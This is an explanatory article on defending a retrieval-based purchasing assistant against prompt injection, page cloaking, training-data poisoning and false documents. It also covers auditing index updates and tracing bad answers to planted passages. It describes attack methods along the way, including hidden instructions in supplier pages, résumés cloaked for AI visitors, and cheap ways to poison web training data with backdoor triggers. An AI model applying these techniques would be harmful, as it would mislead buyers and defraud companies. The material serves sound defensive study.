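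Suppose a buyer asks the purchasing assistant to order 20 pumps from the cheapest approved supplier. The planning model writes the steps before the system opens any web pages: get the list of approved suppliers, look up each price, and place the order with the cheapest. The reading model then reads the suppliers' pages and returns the prices. If one page contains a hidden instruction to email the company's price agreements to an outside address, the instruction can't add that step to the plan.

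An attacker might still change a value inside a permitted step, such as the address the assistant sends the order to. The program therefore records where each value came from and checks it against a rule before each action. One rule could be that a bank account number must come from the company's supplier file. Such rules are more precise than a sandbox, which restricts a program's access to files and networks. A sandbox that permits email also permits an email full of confidential data (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). In AgentDojo, a standard test of agents with tools, CaMeL stopped nearly all injections with little loss of performance.

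*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of both restrictions. Planning without the untrusted text works badly when the next step depends on what the assistant finds, such as when a user asks it to find out why a delivery is late and deal with it. Developers also have to write the rules about data by hand for each tool, which is manageable for a purchasing system with ten tools but not for an assistant that can install thousands.

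Payments need a person's approval as well. A spending limit is a weak substitute, since the fraudulent site that Zscaler tested asked for only $3. Requiring approval for the first payment to any new account, whatever the amount, makes more sense. An ordinary program should take the new account number, the old one and the source of each directly from the records and show them on the approval screen. If the model writes a summary instead, the approver may see the attacker's version of these details.

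### Pages that change before the assistant acts

A check can be correct when it is made and out of date a few seconds later. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It affects agents in particular because they take time to choose an action between reading a page and clicking on it.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. In one case, the agents were told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, but the price rose from $500 to $700 between reading the page and clicking. All ten agents failed every case in which a price, a stock level or another value changed. Three withstood changes in page layout, such as a pop-up appearing over the intended button, because they selected the button itself instead of a position on the screen.

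The proposed defence monitors the page for changes while the agent plans. Just before the agent acts, the defence checks whether anything relevant has changed. If so, it cancels the action and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues added this to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent acted wrongly at least once in every case without the defence, and never with it. Warning the agent in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per action and shortened the period in which an unnoticed change could do harm from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds.

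These results count wrong actions, not completed purchases. Many pages change constantly in harmless ways, such as showing a new advertisement, and each change can stop the agent. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but don't report how often it happens. The defence also checks only the page in the browser, so it would miss a price change made on the seller's server but not displayed. To cover that case, the purchasing assistant could send its maximum price with the order, if the seller's system can reject orders above that price.

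Gaps between checking data and acting on it can also arise outside web pages. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 agent tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and found a possible gap in 56 of them. They combined pairs of tools so that the check and the action ran as one operation, which cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the setting where they measured it. This works only if a fixed rule can decide whether to act, because the model can't consider the result of the check before the action runs. Their three defences together reduced the share of runs with such a gap only from 12% to 8%. One weakness was their automatic detector, which found just 14% of the vulnerable plans that their agent produced.

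Human approval makes the gap between reading data and acting on it much longer. If the assistant prepares an order at 9 a.m. and a manager approves it at 4 p.m., the price or the supplier's audit status may have changed in between. The ordering program should store the values the manager approved and compare them with fresh ones just before it places the order. If they differ, it should request approval again. The fresh values must come from the source itself, not from a search service's stored copy.

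### Why a false fact still gets through

Qu and colleagues offer a useful way to see what all these limits leave uncovered. They distinguish three ways in which untrusted text can lead an agent astray, and name a property that would rule out each one:

- Instruction integrity means that every action goes back to an instruction from the user and not to a command in a document.
- Data-flow integrity means that data reaches only the places where it is allowed to go.
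- Judgment integrity means that hostile text does not distort the agent's reasoning.

A fourth property, tool integrity, concerns malicious add-ons. The paper credits CaMeL with full instruction and data-flow integrity but no judgment integrity. According to the paper, none of the eleven defences it reviews guarantees judgment integrity, because a defence can keep an agent away from commands in a document but not from the evidence the agent has to weigh.

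Suppose a buyer tells the purchasing assistant to order from a supplier if its safety audit is complete, and otherwise to ask the quality manager. The planning model writes both branches in advance. The supplier's website falsely states that the audit is complete, so the assistant places the order. It has followed only the buyer's instruction, sent no data anywhere it shouldn't and used the right bank account. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this "branch steering" and doesn't count it as a breach of the plan, because the buyer's request allowed for both outcomes.

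Even judgment integrity, as Qu and colleagues define it, may not be enough. Their formal condition is

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where J is the agent's decision, q the user's request, d the untrusted data and δ some added text that has no bearing on the right answer. Their example of such text is a research paper that praises itself, which should not affect a reviewer's verdict. A statement that the audit is complete is different, because it bears directly on the decision. A perfectly unbiased reader with no other evidence would believe it too.

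The company can reduce this risk by limiting which sources the assistant may rely on for each action. It could let the assistant place an order only if the auditor's register, or a record checked by company staff, confirms the audit. Text from suppliers and the web could then put an order on hold but never release one. A competitor could still delay a purchase by publishing a false recall notice, so someone would have to review the held orders.

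## Testing a system whose data keeps changing

An operator that has set up these checks and limits still has to test whether the whole system gives sound answers. If the system reads live data, each test result applies to one snapshot of that data, so the purchasing assistant's test results may be out of date after the next nightly wiki run. An audit report should therefore name the snapshot the auditor tested, just as a report on software names the version. Readers can then find out how much of the index has changed since.

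An auditor who tests an assistant on the live web cannot later restore the web as it stood during the test, because nobody keeps a full copy of it. The auditor can save the passages the assistant received for each question. This keeps a record of what the answers were based on, but the same questions may bring up different pages an hour later.

### Pages that differ by visitor

An auditor will often check an answer by opening the cited page in a browser, but the page may differ from what the model read, even if the site's owner has done nothing wrong. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen and colleagues also tested text that a page adds with JavaScript, which runs in the visitor's browser. The search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI never returned this text. xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a long page. After a page returned an error and then recovered, Anthropic's service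 kept reporting the error for as long as the test ran, up to about 11 hours.

If a supplier's website loads its price table with JavaScript, a buyer may see today's prices while the assistant sees none. The assistant might then quote an old price from a notice, and an auditor viewing the website would wrongly conclude that the assistant had misread the page.

The supplier's server log may not show whether a system has read the supplier's data. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced unique markers from test websites into chatbots' answers and found that many of the chatbots seem to take text from search engines' results instead of visiting the site.

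Another problem for auditors who use a crawler is that many sites treat automated visitors differently. According to *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), 7–15% of 10,000 websites gave automated browsers a "soft block", something short of an outright refusal, and most of these blocks came from software that detects bots. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which a crawler revisited pages that 30 people had browsed and missed 45% of the sites where those people had encountered one kind of tracking.

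A site's owner can exploit such differences on purpose, which is called cloaking. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetching programs identify themselves by name, so a single server rule can send them a different page. Agents that imitate a person's browser are harder to detect, but *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that six AI web agents could be identified by inconsistencies in their request headers, the technical details sent with each request.

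SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a test with five invented job candidates. One candidate's page showed an inflated résumé to AI visitors and a modest one to everyone else. OpenAI's Atlas browser gave her 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that people see, she got 26 points and came last. The other four candidates' scores were the same both times, so the altered résumé almost certainly caused the difference. SPLX sells AI security and reports only this one ranking, but the attack depends little on the model because the model just scored the text it received.

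It is unclear how common cloaking against AI systems is. Zychlinski (2025) proposed mapping it in *A Whole New World*, using crawlers that pose as different kinds of visitor and compare the content they receive. Many differences would be harmless, such as advertisements or regional prices, so an auditor of the purchasing assistant should compare specific facts: the price, the recall status and the bank account.

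The best evidence is the text the model received. Anthropic's fetch tool returns this text with the retrieval time, and the assistant can log both. An auditor can then compare the logged text with the page in an ordinary browser. If the logged text shows a clean safety record but the browser shows a recall, either the copy is old or the site is cloaking, and the retrieval time helps the auditor tell which.

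### How training data compares

Auditors of training data face a version of the same problem. Some publishers release a training set as a list of web addresses, and each user downloads whatever is at those addresses at the time. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this by buying web domains that had expired since the publisher made the list. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. They called the attack split-view poisoning because the publisher and the later user see different content at the same address.

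A publisher can store a hash of each file so that anyone who downloads the file later can check that it hasn't changed. Publishers of six of the ten datasets in the study adopted such checks. The checks also reject files with harmless changes, such as a resized image, and they don't show that the original file was sound.

The study's second attack, called frontrunning, targets collections that are copied on a schedule. Wikipedia's editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot procedure visited articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore edit an article just before it was copied, and the false text would stay in the snapshot after editors removed it from the site.

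The purchasing assistant's nightly indexing of the wiki has the same weakness. An employee could raise an approval limit at 1:55 a.m. and restore it at 2:30. The wiki would look correct all day while the assistant repeated the false limit. Carlini and colleagues suggest collecting pages in random order, or delaying new content until moderators have had time to correct it. The manufacturer could vary the indexing time, or index only edits that have remained in place for a few hours.

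Later work found a way into training data that needs neither expired domains nor good timing. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in a training set. They simulated the posting and followed the text through the usual filters:

P = 3.4% (the page has comments) × 71.9% (the comment survives text extraction) × 5.5% (the page passes the filters) ≈ 0.13%

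Earlier research found that 250 poisoned documents can plant a hidden trigger in a model. At a success rate of 0.13% per page, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place that many, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. In their tests on small models, training on planted comments shifted which of two companies a model favoured. Later training on clean conversations reduced the effect to about 40% of its original size in the smallest model and under 15% in larger ones. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that public services now generate poisoned text for crawlers to collect.

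A frozen training set greatly helps an auditor because its owner can hash the whole collection, and test results stay valid as long as nobody changes the model's weights or settings. But the collection is far too large for people to read, and connecting an answer to a particular document is hard. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls making that connection a "fundamental open problem". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains that calculating the effect of removing one training example was intractable at the scale of its models, so the team searched for training text that resembles the output. Resemblance can mislead, so *DataDignity* (2026) tests such methods with decoy documents that are on the right topic but lack the facts behind the answer.

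Retrieval makes this part of the audit much easier, because the system can log the few passages behind each answer and the operator can remove a bad one immediately. However, test results don't last, because the data keeps changing. The purchasing assistant has the problems of both live data and training data, because its model reads live data and also learned from web text.

### Separating changes from ordinary variation

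If testers ask the same questions before and after an index update and count the answers that changed, they will overestimate the update's effect, because a model can answer the same question differently even when the index has not changed. Comparing average accuracy can hide the effect, because accuracy stays the same if an update corrects ten answers and spoils ten others.

Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, proposed a method that deals with both problems, the Snapshot Compatibility Audit. It has four stages:

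1. Choose the questions without regard to how the system answers them. Keep the model, the prompt, the settings and the number of retrieved passages the same for both snapshots.
2. Ask each question at least twice on each snapshot. Keep every answer, including "unknown", because replacing bad answers would distort the measure of ordinary variation.
3. Have a judge decide which answers mean the same, without knowing which snapshot they came from or which answer is correct.
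4. Calculate the answer churn, read the answers that changed, and decide whether to release the update.

Let O₁ and O₂ be the two answers from the old snapshot, and N₁ and N₂ the two from the new one. The function k is 1 if two answers mean the same and 0 if they don't. For each question, the agreement within snapshots is

w = ½ [k(O₁, O₂) + k(N₁, N₂)]

and the agreement across snapshots is

c = ¼ [k(O₁, N₁) + k(O₁, N₂) + k(O₂, N₁) + k(O₂, N₂)]

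The question's score is w − c, and the answer churn is the average score over all questions. Three toy questions show how this works:

| Old snapshot | New snapshot | Within (w) | Across (c) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | B, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, A | A, B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B | A, B | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the system always gave one answer before the update and always gave another afterwards, so the question gets the full score. In the second row, the system gave two different answers on the new snapshot. Agreement within the two snapshots averages 0.5, the same as agreement across them, so the score is 0. The one new answer could be ordinary variation.

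The negative score in the third row offsets complete switches that happen by chance, so that the average score is 0 when nothing has changed. Suppose the system picks A or B at random on both snapshots. It will produce a complete switch like the one in the first row, which scores 1, one time in eight, and a mixed pair on both snapshots, which scores −0.5, one time in four. All other results score 0, so the average is ⅛ × 1 − ¼ × 0.5 = 0.

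### What the audit found

Ning and Li tested the method on 400 questions from Natural Questions, using the FineWeb collection of web pages. The old snapshot gave access to one of the collection's seven parts, and the new snapshot gave access to all seven. A DeepSeek model answered each question twice per snapshot, using the top eight documents. Both answers on a snapshot used the same documents, so differences between them came from the model alone.

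Answers from different snapshots disagreed in 21.1% of comparisons, and repeated answers from the same snapshot disagreed in 10.9%. The difference, called answer churn, is 10.25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 13.4). About half of the apparent change was therefore ordinary variation between repeated answers. Comparing wording instead of meaning would have been far more misleading, because 81% of answers differed in wording across snapshots, but 75% also differed between repeats on one snapshot.

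Most of the churn came from 40 questions on which the system switched answers completely. When asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it named the *Devastator* twice with the small collection and the *Executor*, a different ship, twice with the large one. Some switches were improvements. For example, the system could name the actor who played Jill Bigelow in the series *Line of Duty* only with the larger collection.

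Exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that match a reference answer apart from details such as punctuation, fell by only 1.5 points. Among 800 pairs of old and new answers, 46 went from matching to non-matching and 34 went from non-matching to matching, for a net loss of 12, or 1.5%. In another 155 pairs, the old and new answers differed but neither matched the reference, which does not affect exact-match accuracy.

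Exact match slightly exaggerates the contrast between churn and accuracy because it counts a full sentence as wrong even when it contains the right name. That is why only about 17% of answers matched before the update and 15% after it. A more lenient measure would probably have detected some of the changes, but gains and losses would still cancel out in any average.

The churn also depends heavily on the questions. Churn was only 2.1 points on 200 questions from TriviaQA, a quiz collection, and accuracy rose by 1.25 points. A second DeepSeek model, tested on 100 of the original 400 questions, had churn of 8.75 points while its accuracy rose by 3 points.

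Nobody attacked the system in any of these tests, but as the corpus grew, only about one of the top eight documents stayed the same on average. Churn therefore indicates that the corpus has changed, which can happen without an attack. A nightly wiki update changes the corpus far less, so it should normally cause far less churn.

Low churn doesn't rule out an attack either. If an attacker changes the answer to one of the test's 400 questions, churn rises by at most 0.25 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the estimate. If the targeted question isn't in the test, churn doesn't rise at all. For security, a list of the answers that changed is more useful than the average.

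### Changing the data on purpose

The audit shows that answers changed, but someone still has to work out whether they should have. Metamorphic testing avoids some of this work by making a known change to the data and checking whether it has the expected effect on the answer. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a document should not change the answer, but changing the fact that the question asks about should. The tester needs only a rule for how the answers before and after the change should relate, not a list of correct answers.

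Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, applied this to RAG with 11 kinds of change. Some altered the documents or search settings, which meant indexing or retrieving again, and others altered the passages after retrieval. Four of the five question sets were about company finances, and the fifth, RepLiQA, used invented people and events. They took 300 questions from each set and produced 28,500 altered cases in all. The table gives the share of cases in which the system broke the rule, with the range across the five question sets.

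| Change | Faults when made before retrieval | Faults when made after retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Add a statement that contradicts the document | 11.5–27.6% | 18.0–27.0% |
| Split passages in two | 5.0–14.7% | 2.0–9.0% |
| Move the boundaries between passages | 7.3–11.0% | 1.3–8.3% |
| Merge neighbouring passages | 2.3–8.1% | Not applicable |
| Use a different embedding model | 0–13.6% | Not applicable |
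| Retrieve three passages instead of one | 2.1–9.3% | Not applicable |
| Add unrelated sentences | 2.9–11.4% | 1.0–9.3% |
| Add filler on the right topic | 1.4–7.8% | 2.0–9.3% |
| Add fragments of code or other data | 1.3–7.4% | 2.3–9.0% |
| Add garbled sentences | 1.9–8.2% | 2.0–9.3% |
| Add typing errors | 2.3–9.0% | 1.9–9.7% |

The average for each question set was between 4.9% and 10.2%. Some faults came from changes that an operator might not record as an update. When asked what obstacle a runner had faced in her marathon training, the system first answered correctly that she had sprained her ankle. After Kim and colleagues moved the passage boundaries, it answered that she had struggled to combine running with a full-time job. The documents had not changed, but the system had retrieved a different piece of text.

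These rates don't apply directly to other systems. The test system used GPT-5-mini and normally retrieved a single passage, which probably made it sensitive to where passages begin and end. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that it had answered correctly ten times in a row, so the original answers were stable. But the researchers didn't repeat the questions after each change, so some of the faults may be ordinary variation in the system's answers.

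The high rates for contradictions are especially hard to interpret. In one of the study's examples, the system counts as faulty because it ignored a planted contradiction, while in another, a stronger model counts as faulty because it believed one. An operator worried about poisoning can't use a figure that mixes the two, and has to decide in advance which sources may overrule which. For example, the purchasing assistant should change its answer about a supplier's safety audit if the auditor's register contradicts an old wiki page, but not if the supplier's own website contradicts the register.

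Kim and colleagues also compared metamorphic testing with RAGAS, a widely used set of automatic metrics for RAG answers. One of these metrics measures whether the retrieved text supports the answer, so a false answer copied faithfully from a false document scores well. On F1, a combined measure of missed faults and false alarms in which 1 is perfect, metamorphic testing scored 0.93 to 1.00 and the best RAGAS metric scored 0.57. The comparison favours metamorphic testing because every question started from a correct answer, so for most of the changes, checking whether the answer stayed the same was nearly equivalent to checking whether it was correct.

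Faults are easier to find than to repair. Three fixes (retrieving more passages, using a stronger model and adding a reranker) between them repaired 43% of the faults, but only 10% of those on RepLiQA.

### When the auditor has a different version

Both methods assume that the tester can see or control the corpus. An outside auditor may only be able to question the system and compare the answers with the auditor's own copy of the documents. If the auditor's price list is a day newer than the system's index, every price that changed overnight will look like an error, and a poisoned price may go unnoticed among the outdated ones.

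*Rent-a-RAG* (Goultiaev Tolstokorov, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a mismatch on a different kind of audit, meant to help companies detect unpaid reuse of documents they license to a RAG operator. The company heavily rewords its documents, while keeping their meaning, to add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that partly survives when a model answers from them. An auditor with the secret key looks for the pattern across many answers.

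The experiment simulated an operator that answers from an old copy by keeping the answers fixed and replacing part of the auditor's documents with newer versions that had no watermark. The evidence score in the table is the number of standard deviations above what chance would produce.

| Auditor's documents replaced | Median evidence score | Reuse detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.3 | 30 of 30 audits |
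| 10% | 11.2 | 30 of 30 |
| 25% | 8.9 | 30 of 30 |
| 50% | 5.9 | 29 of 30 |

No audit implicated the wrong company, so an audit can tolerate a large mismatch if it adds up weak evidence from dozens of answers. But the newer versions kept the meaning of the old ones, so the study doesn't show what happens when the facts change. An audit that checks individual facts can reach a wrong conclusion because of a single changed document. The operator should therefore give that kind of auditor the snapshot's identifier and a list of document hashes, so that the auditor can exclude every document that differs between the two copies.

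### A release test for the purchasing assistant

These methods can be combined into a test that each nightly wiki update must pass before buyers see it. Ning and Li recommend such a test but did not try one. The numbers below are only illustrative.

The manufacturer first chooses 200 questions. Forty are critical because a wrong answer could cost money or put someone in danger. These include who may approve an order above a certain amount, which parts are under recall, and what a buyer must do when a supplier's bank details change. Each critical question has an approved answer and a named person responsible for it. The other 160 cover what buyers ask on an ordinary day. Staff keep the list private because an attacker who knew it could target other questions.

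Each night, the software builds the new index alongside the old one. The assistant answers every ordinary question twice and every critical question five times on each index, or 1,040 answers in total. Both indexes have to use the same saved web pages and supplier notices, as otherwise a change on the web could look like an effect of the wiki. A judge model then compares the answers, and the software applies these rules:

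| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| A critical answer is wrong on the new index, and a second round confirms it | Block the update |
| An approved change should have altered a critical answer but did not | Block the update |
| Churn on the ordinary questions exceeds the threshold | Hold the update until someone has read the changed answers |
| None of these | Release the update |

The second round is necessary because chance errors would otherwise block most updates. If the assistant gets each critical question wrong 1% of the time by chance, at least one of the 40 × 5 = 200 critical answers on the new index will be wrong on 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87% of nights. The software should ask any failed question ten more times and block the update only if at least two of the ten new answers are wrong. This reduces needless blocks to about one every four months.

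Requiring a second round to confirm a wrong answer also raises the chance of missing an attack that works only occasionally. If a planted passage makes the assistant give the wrong answer 30% of the time, five answers will include at least one wrong one 83% of the time, and the second round will confirm it 85% of the time. The test therefore catches the passage on about 71% of nights. If the passage works nearly every time, the test is almost certain to catch it. The company can run more repeats for the few questions on which a single wrong answer could be disastrous.

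The threshold for churn has to come from the assistant's own history. Staff can rerun the test on 20 past updates they know to be sound. If the highest churn was 2 points, a threshold of 3 would be reasonable. Each question that switches completely adds 100 / 160 = 0.625 points, so five such questions are enough to exceed that threshold.

Suppose the travel department rewrites its policy and six ordinary answers switch. The churn is 3.75 points, so the software holds the update. A reviewer sees that all six questions are about travel, finds the approved rewrite and releases the update. As Ning and Li point out, churn alone doesn't justify blocking a release. On another night, the churn is close to zero, but the assistant now says a manager must approve orders above $50,000 instead of $5,000. Nobody has approved this change, so the software blocks the update, and staff use the page's history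 to trace the change to an edit made at 1:55 a.m.

Blocking an update because of one suspect page also holds back everything else in it, including corrections. The software could instead leave out only that page and test the rest again. Urgent recalls need a separate route that doesn't wait for this test. The alerts on unusual index changes can help reviewers decide which changed answers to read first.

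The company should also check that the test works. Once a month, someone could put a harmless false statement, such as a wrong approval limit, into a copy of the wiki and see whether the software blocks it. They could also reformat a few pages without changing any facts and check that every critical answer stays the same.

A nightly test can't cover a supplier notice that arrives at 10 in the morning or a website that changes at noon. To catch these changes, the company can put the critical questions to the running assistant every hour, and again whenever a notice mentions bank details or a recall. By the time such a test fails, a buyer may already have seen the wrong answer, so the test is useful only if the company has stored a sound snapshot and can restore it quickly.

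## Tracing and reversing a bad update

When a test fails or a buyer reports a wrong answer, staff have to find out which text caused the error, who else received it and what to undo. They can do this only if the system kept the right records when it gave the answer.

### What to record for each answer

To reconstruct an answer later, the operator needs:

- the question, the search queries the system wrote from it, and the answer
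- the identifier and rank of each passage the search returned
- the exact text the model received, with a hash of each passage
- the source of each passage, its author if known, and the time of retrieval
- the versions of the index, the model and the prompt
- every action the system took and every note it saved

Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend logging each retrieved passage's identifier or address, rank, hash and provenance, partly because a changed hash reveals an unexpected edit. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) also store the complete input and each passage's position in it. If a search returns ten passages and the system cuts the last three to save space, the stored input shows that those three can't have influenced the answer.

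A web address can't replace a copy of the text the model read, because the page may since have changed or disappeared, or the model may have received a different version from the one people see. Even if the page is the same, the address doesn't show which part the model read. If a search service returns only an answer and its citations, the operator can't record the source text.

Keeping the text costs little. Suppose a large system gives 100,000 answers a day, each from ten passages of 2 kB:

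Full text: 100,000 × 10 × 2 kB = 2 GB a day

Hashes only: 100,000 × 10 × 32 bytes = 32 MB a day

The hashes are much smaller, but a hash only proves a match with text that someone has kept elsewhere. If the attacker deletes the page and nobody has a copy, the hash can't be used to recover what the page contained. It is better to store each distinct passage once and have the answer records refer to it by its hash. If the million passages used in a day include only 50,000 different ones, their text takes 100 MB and the references 32 MB. The purchasing assistant, at perhaps 1,000 answers a day, would need 20 MB a day even if it stored every duplicate.

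Privacy is a harder problem than storage. The records contain buyers' questions and any personal data in the passages, so the company must search them too when it has to erase someone's data. In databases such as PostgreSQL, a deleted value disappears from query results immediately but may stay in storage until a cleanup process runs, according to *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*.

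The company therefore has to set a retention period, restrict who can read the records, and accept that it can't fully investigate older answers. Some defences also limit later investigation to save space. RADAR, for instance, carries forward its previous answer but not the old documents, which an investigator would need.

### Asking what the index contained on a given day

Answer records show what the model read for questions that people asked. To find out what it would have read for other questions, staff need the index as it was at the time. The system doesn't have to save a full copy every night. It can store the times at which each passage entered and left the index, and search only the passages for which

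entered ≤ t < left

where t is the moment under investigation. The date on which a fact takes effect needs a separate field. A notice that arrives on Monday may announce a price that applies from next month, so "what did the assistant have on Tuesday?" and "what was the price on Tuesday?" can have different answers.

Ordinary retrieval handles several versions of a document badly because they all resemble the question. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) builds an index that links each document to its versions, each version to its passages, and consecutive versions to a list of the changes between them. The changes come from published change logs or from an automatic comparison of the texts. A language model decides whether a question concerns the content of a version, the list of versions or a change, and the system searches accordingly.

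The test used 100 questions about 34 software documents. It compared the system with several others, including GraphRAG, which builds a network of the things and relationships that documents mention. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with DeepSeek-R1 70B.

| Type of question | Number | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 60 | 77 | 70 | 93 |
| Which versions exist | 20 | 35 | 80 | 100 |
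| What changed | 20 | 25 | 30 | 70 |
| All | 100 | 58 | 64 | 90 |

VersionRAG correctly answered all 20 content questions that named a version, while ordinary RAG correctly answered 55% of them. The choice of model matters a lot. With the small Llama 3 8B, VersionRAG's overall score fell to 55%, compared with 47% for ordinary RAG.

Changes missing from the change log are the most relevant to an investigation, because an attacker won't announce an edit. VersionRAG found six out of ten of these, while the other systems found one at most. The sample is very small, and Huwiler and colleagues warn that the detection rate may be too low for security work. Comparing the stored texts exactly is safer when staff already know which page to check.

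VersionRAG also can't match calendar dates to versions, so it would need a separate table of dates to answer a question about "last Tuesday". It is designed for documents with clear version labels, which a wiki might provide. According to the paper, continuous streams such as news would need a different approach. Supplier notices probably would too.

### Tracing a wrong answer to a passage

In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented RAGForensics, which they describe as the first traceback system for RAG. Given a question and the wrong answer a user reported, it retrieves the top passages again and asks a language model whether each one encourages that answer. It sets aside those that do and retrieves replacements, repeating the check until it has a full set of passages that look harmless. In tests with three attacks on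 three question sets, it classified 97.4–99.6% of passages correctly.

RAGForensics is vulnerable because its judge has to read the attacker's text. In *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), largely the same team tested it on attacks that make a system refuse to answer. Against one of these, Phantom, it missed 79% of the planted passages on Natural Questions and 87% on HotpotQA, because instructions in the passages misled the judge. Another attack, BadRAG, would still have succeeded at least 69% of the time after everything RAGForensics flagged was deleted.

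Their newer system, RAGOrigin, relies on measurements instead of a judge's opinion of each passage:

1. It goes down the ranked list in batches, usually of five passages, and generates an answer from each batch. It stops once half of the batches no longer produce the wrong answer.
2. It gives every passage in those batches three scores: how close its embedding is to the question's (ES), how well a small model can predict the question from the passage (SC), and how likely the passage makes the wrong answer (GC).
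3. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them, so that the responsibility score is RS = (ES + SC + GC) / 3.
4. It splits the passages into two groups by this score and flags the higher-scoring group.

In the main tests, covering nine attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin missed at most about 1% of planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean ones among the few passages it examined. It took about two seconds per incident on a machine with eight GPUs. It needed to look beyond the top five passages, because a version that examined only those missed up to 80% of the planted ones. Any planted passages that remain can move up the ranking and cause the same error once staff delete the others.

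RAGOrigin still worked after the researchers added ten relevant passages per question between the wrong answer and the investigation. They didn't test what happens if the planted passage has been removed. If an employee reverses a wiki edit right after the nightly run, the next night's index won't contain it, so staff would have to run the search on the old snapshot. Most tests of both systems used at least five planted passages per question, and the results may not carry over to an attack with only one.

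RAGCharacter, Cui and Liu's system, looks for the words in a passage that caused a wrong answer. It works from the stored input, so later changes to the index don't affect it. It hides part of the input, runs the model again and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. It first hides the place where the wrong answer appears in the text. If that fails, it tries whole passages, then sentences, then phrases, and finally shortens the phrase as far as it can.

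Its overlap with the planted text scored 0.86–0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69–0.96 on MS-MARCO, depending on the attack, where 1 is a perfect match. These figures cover only answers that matched a planted falsehood, and Cui and Liu acknowledge that the method may favour attacks that state the false answer openly. They also do not guarantee that deleting the phrase will work after re-indexing, since the edited text gets a new embedding and may be cut into different passages.

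Other methods target very long inputs. *TracLLM* (2025) tests traceback with 50 retrieved passages per question, and *AttnTrace* (2025) uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model drew on each part of the input. An operator that uses a model through an API usually can't see those weights.

None of these methods can distinguish a malicious passage from one that is merely wrong. RAGOrigin suggests asking the model the same question without documents, since the same wrong answer would point to the model's own knowledge. This check correctly recognised 97% of errors that no attack had caused. It is less useful for the purchasing assistant, because a model can't know a supplier's bank account number without documents, so the result would be the same whether the false number came from a thief or a typing error.

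A report of a wrong answer can also be dishonest. If a supplier complains that a true recall notice is false, the software will correctly identify the notice as the cause of the answer, and staff may delete it. Someone therefore has to confirm that the answer was wrong before anyone removes a document.

### An incident at the purchasing assistant

Suppose the manufacturer hasn't yet introduced a hold on changed bank details. At 10:05 on Monday, an attacker using the pump manufacturer's hijacked account sends the false bank notice. On Thursday afternoon, the real supplier phones to ask why its invoices are unpaid. Between the notice and the call, the assistant has given about 3,500 answers. The numbers are invented, but the order of the steps matters.

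Staff stop all payments to the new account and call the bank, because money gets harder to recover with every hour. They also stop the assistant from answering questions about bank details. To preserve the evidence, they suspend the automatic deletion of old records and, before changing anything, copy the index, caches and stored memory to a place that neither the assistant nor the supplier feed can write to.

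The record of one affected buyer's answer shows that the model read four notices, three with the old account number and one with the new. To find which notice changed the answer, staff hide each one in turn and run the same model and prompt several times. The old account number comes back only when they hide Monday's notice. The supplier confirms by phone that it did not send that notice.

**Staff look for every answer and action the notice may have affected.** They search for its identifier and find 38 answers whose input included the notice. Of these, 22 repeated the false account number, and the action log links them to five prepared payments, two of which have gone out. Staff search by document identifier as well as by passage hash because splitting the notice into different passages would have changed the hash. They then check everything else the hijacked account sent and find a false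 price. They also search for the false account number and find that a buyer had copied it into a wiki page.

The notice has to be removed from the index, the search caches, any summaries made from it and the assistant's memory. The wiki page needs to be corrected rather than deleted, because the rest of it is sound.

Staff restore a clean version by starting from Sunday night's clean snapshot and reapplying the later additions and deletions. Restoring the snapshot unchanged would lose three days of genuine notices, perhaps including a recall, and bring back anything staff had deleted since Sunday, such as personal data. They leave out everything from the hijacked account until the supplier has confirmed it. They also block the false notice at ingestion, because the next full crawl could otherwise import it again.

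The restored index has to pass the usual release test. Staff add the questions that led to the 38 answers and ask them through the affected buyers' accounts, because the notes stored there may differ from those in other accounts.

**Notifying those affected.** Each buyer needs to know which answer was wrong, what the correct account number is and which orders to check. The finance department and the supplier need the list of payments, because restoring the index doesn't recover the two that have already gone out. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that people also need a way to challenge a repair that the operator considers finished. A buyer who still gets the false number should know whom to call.

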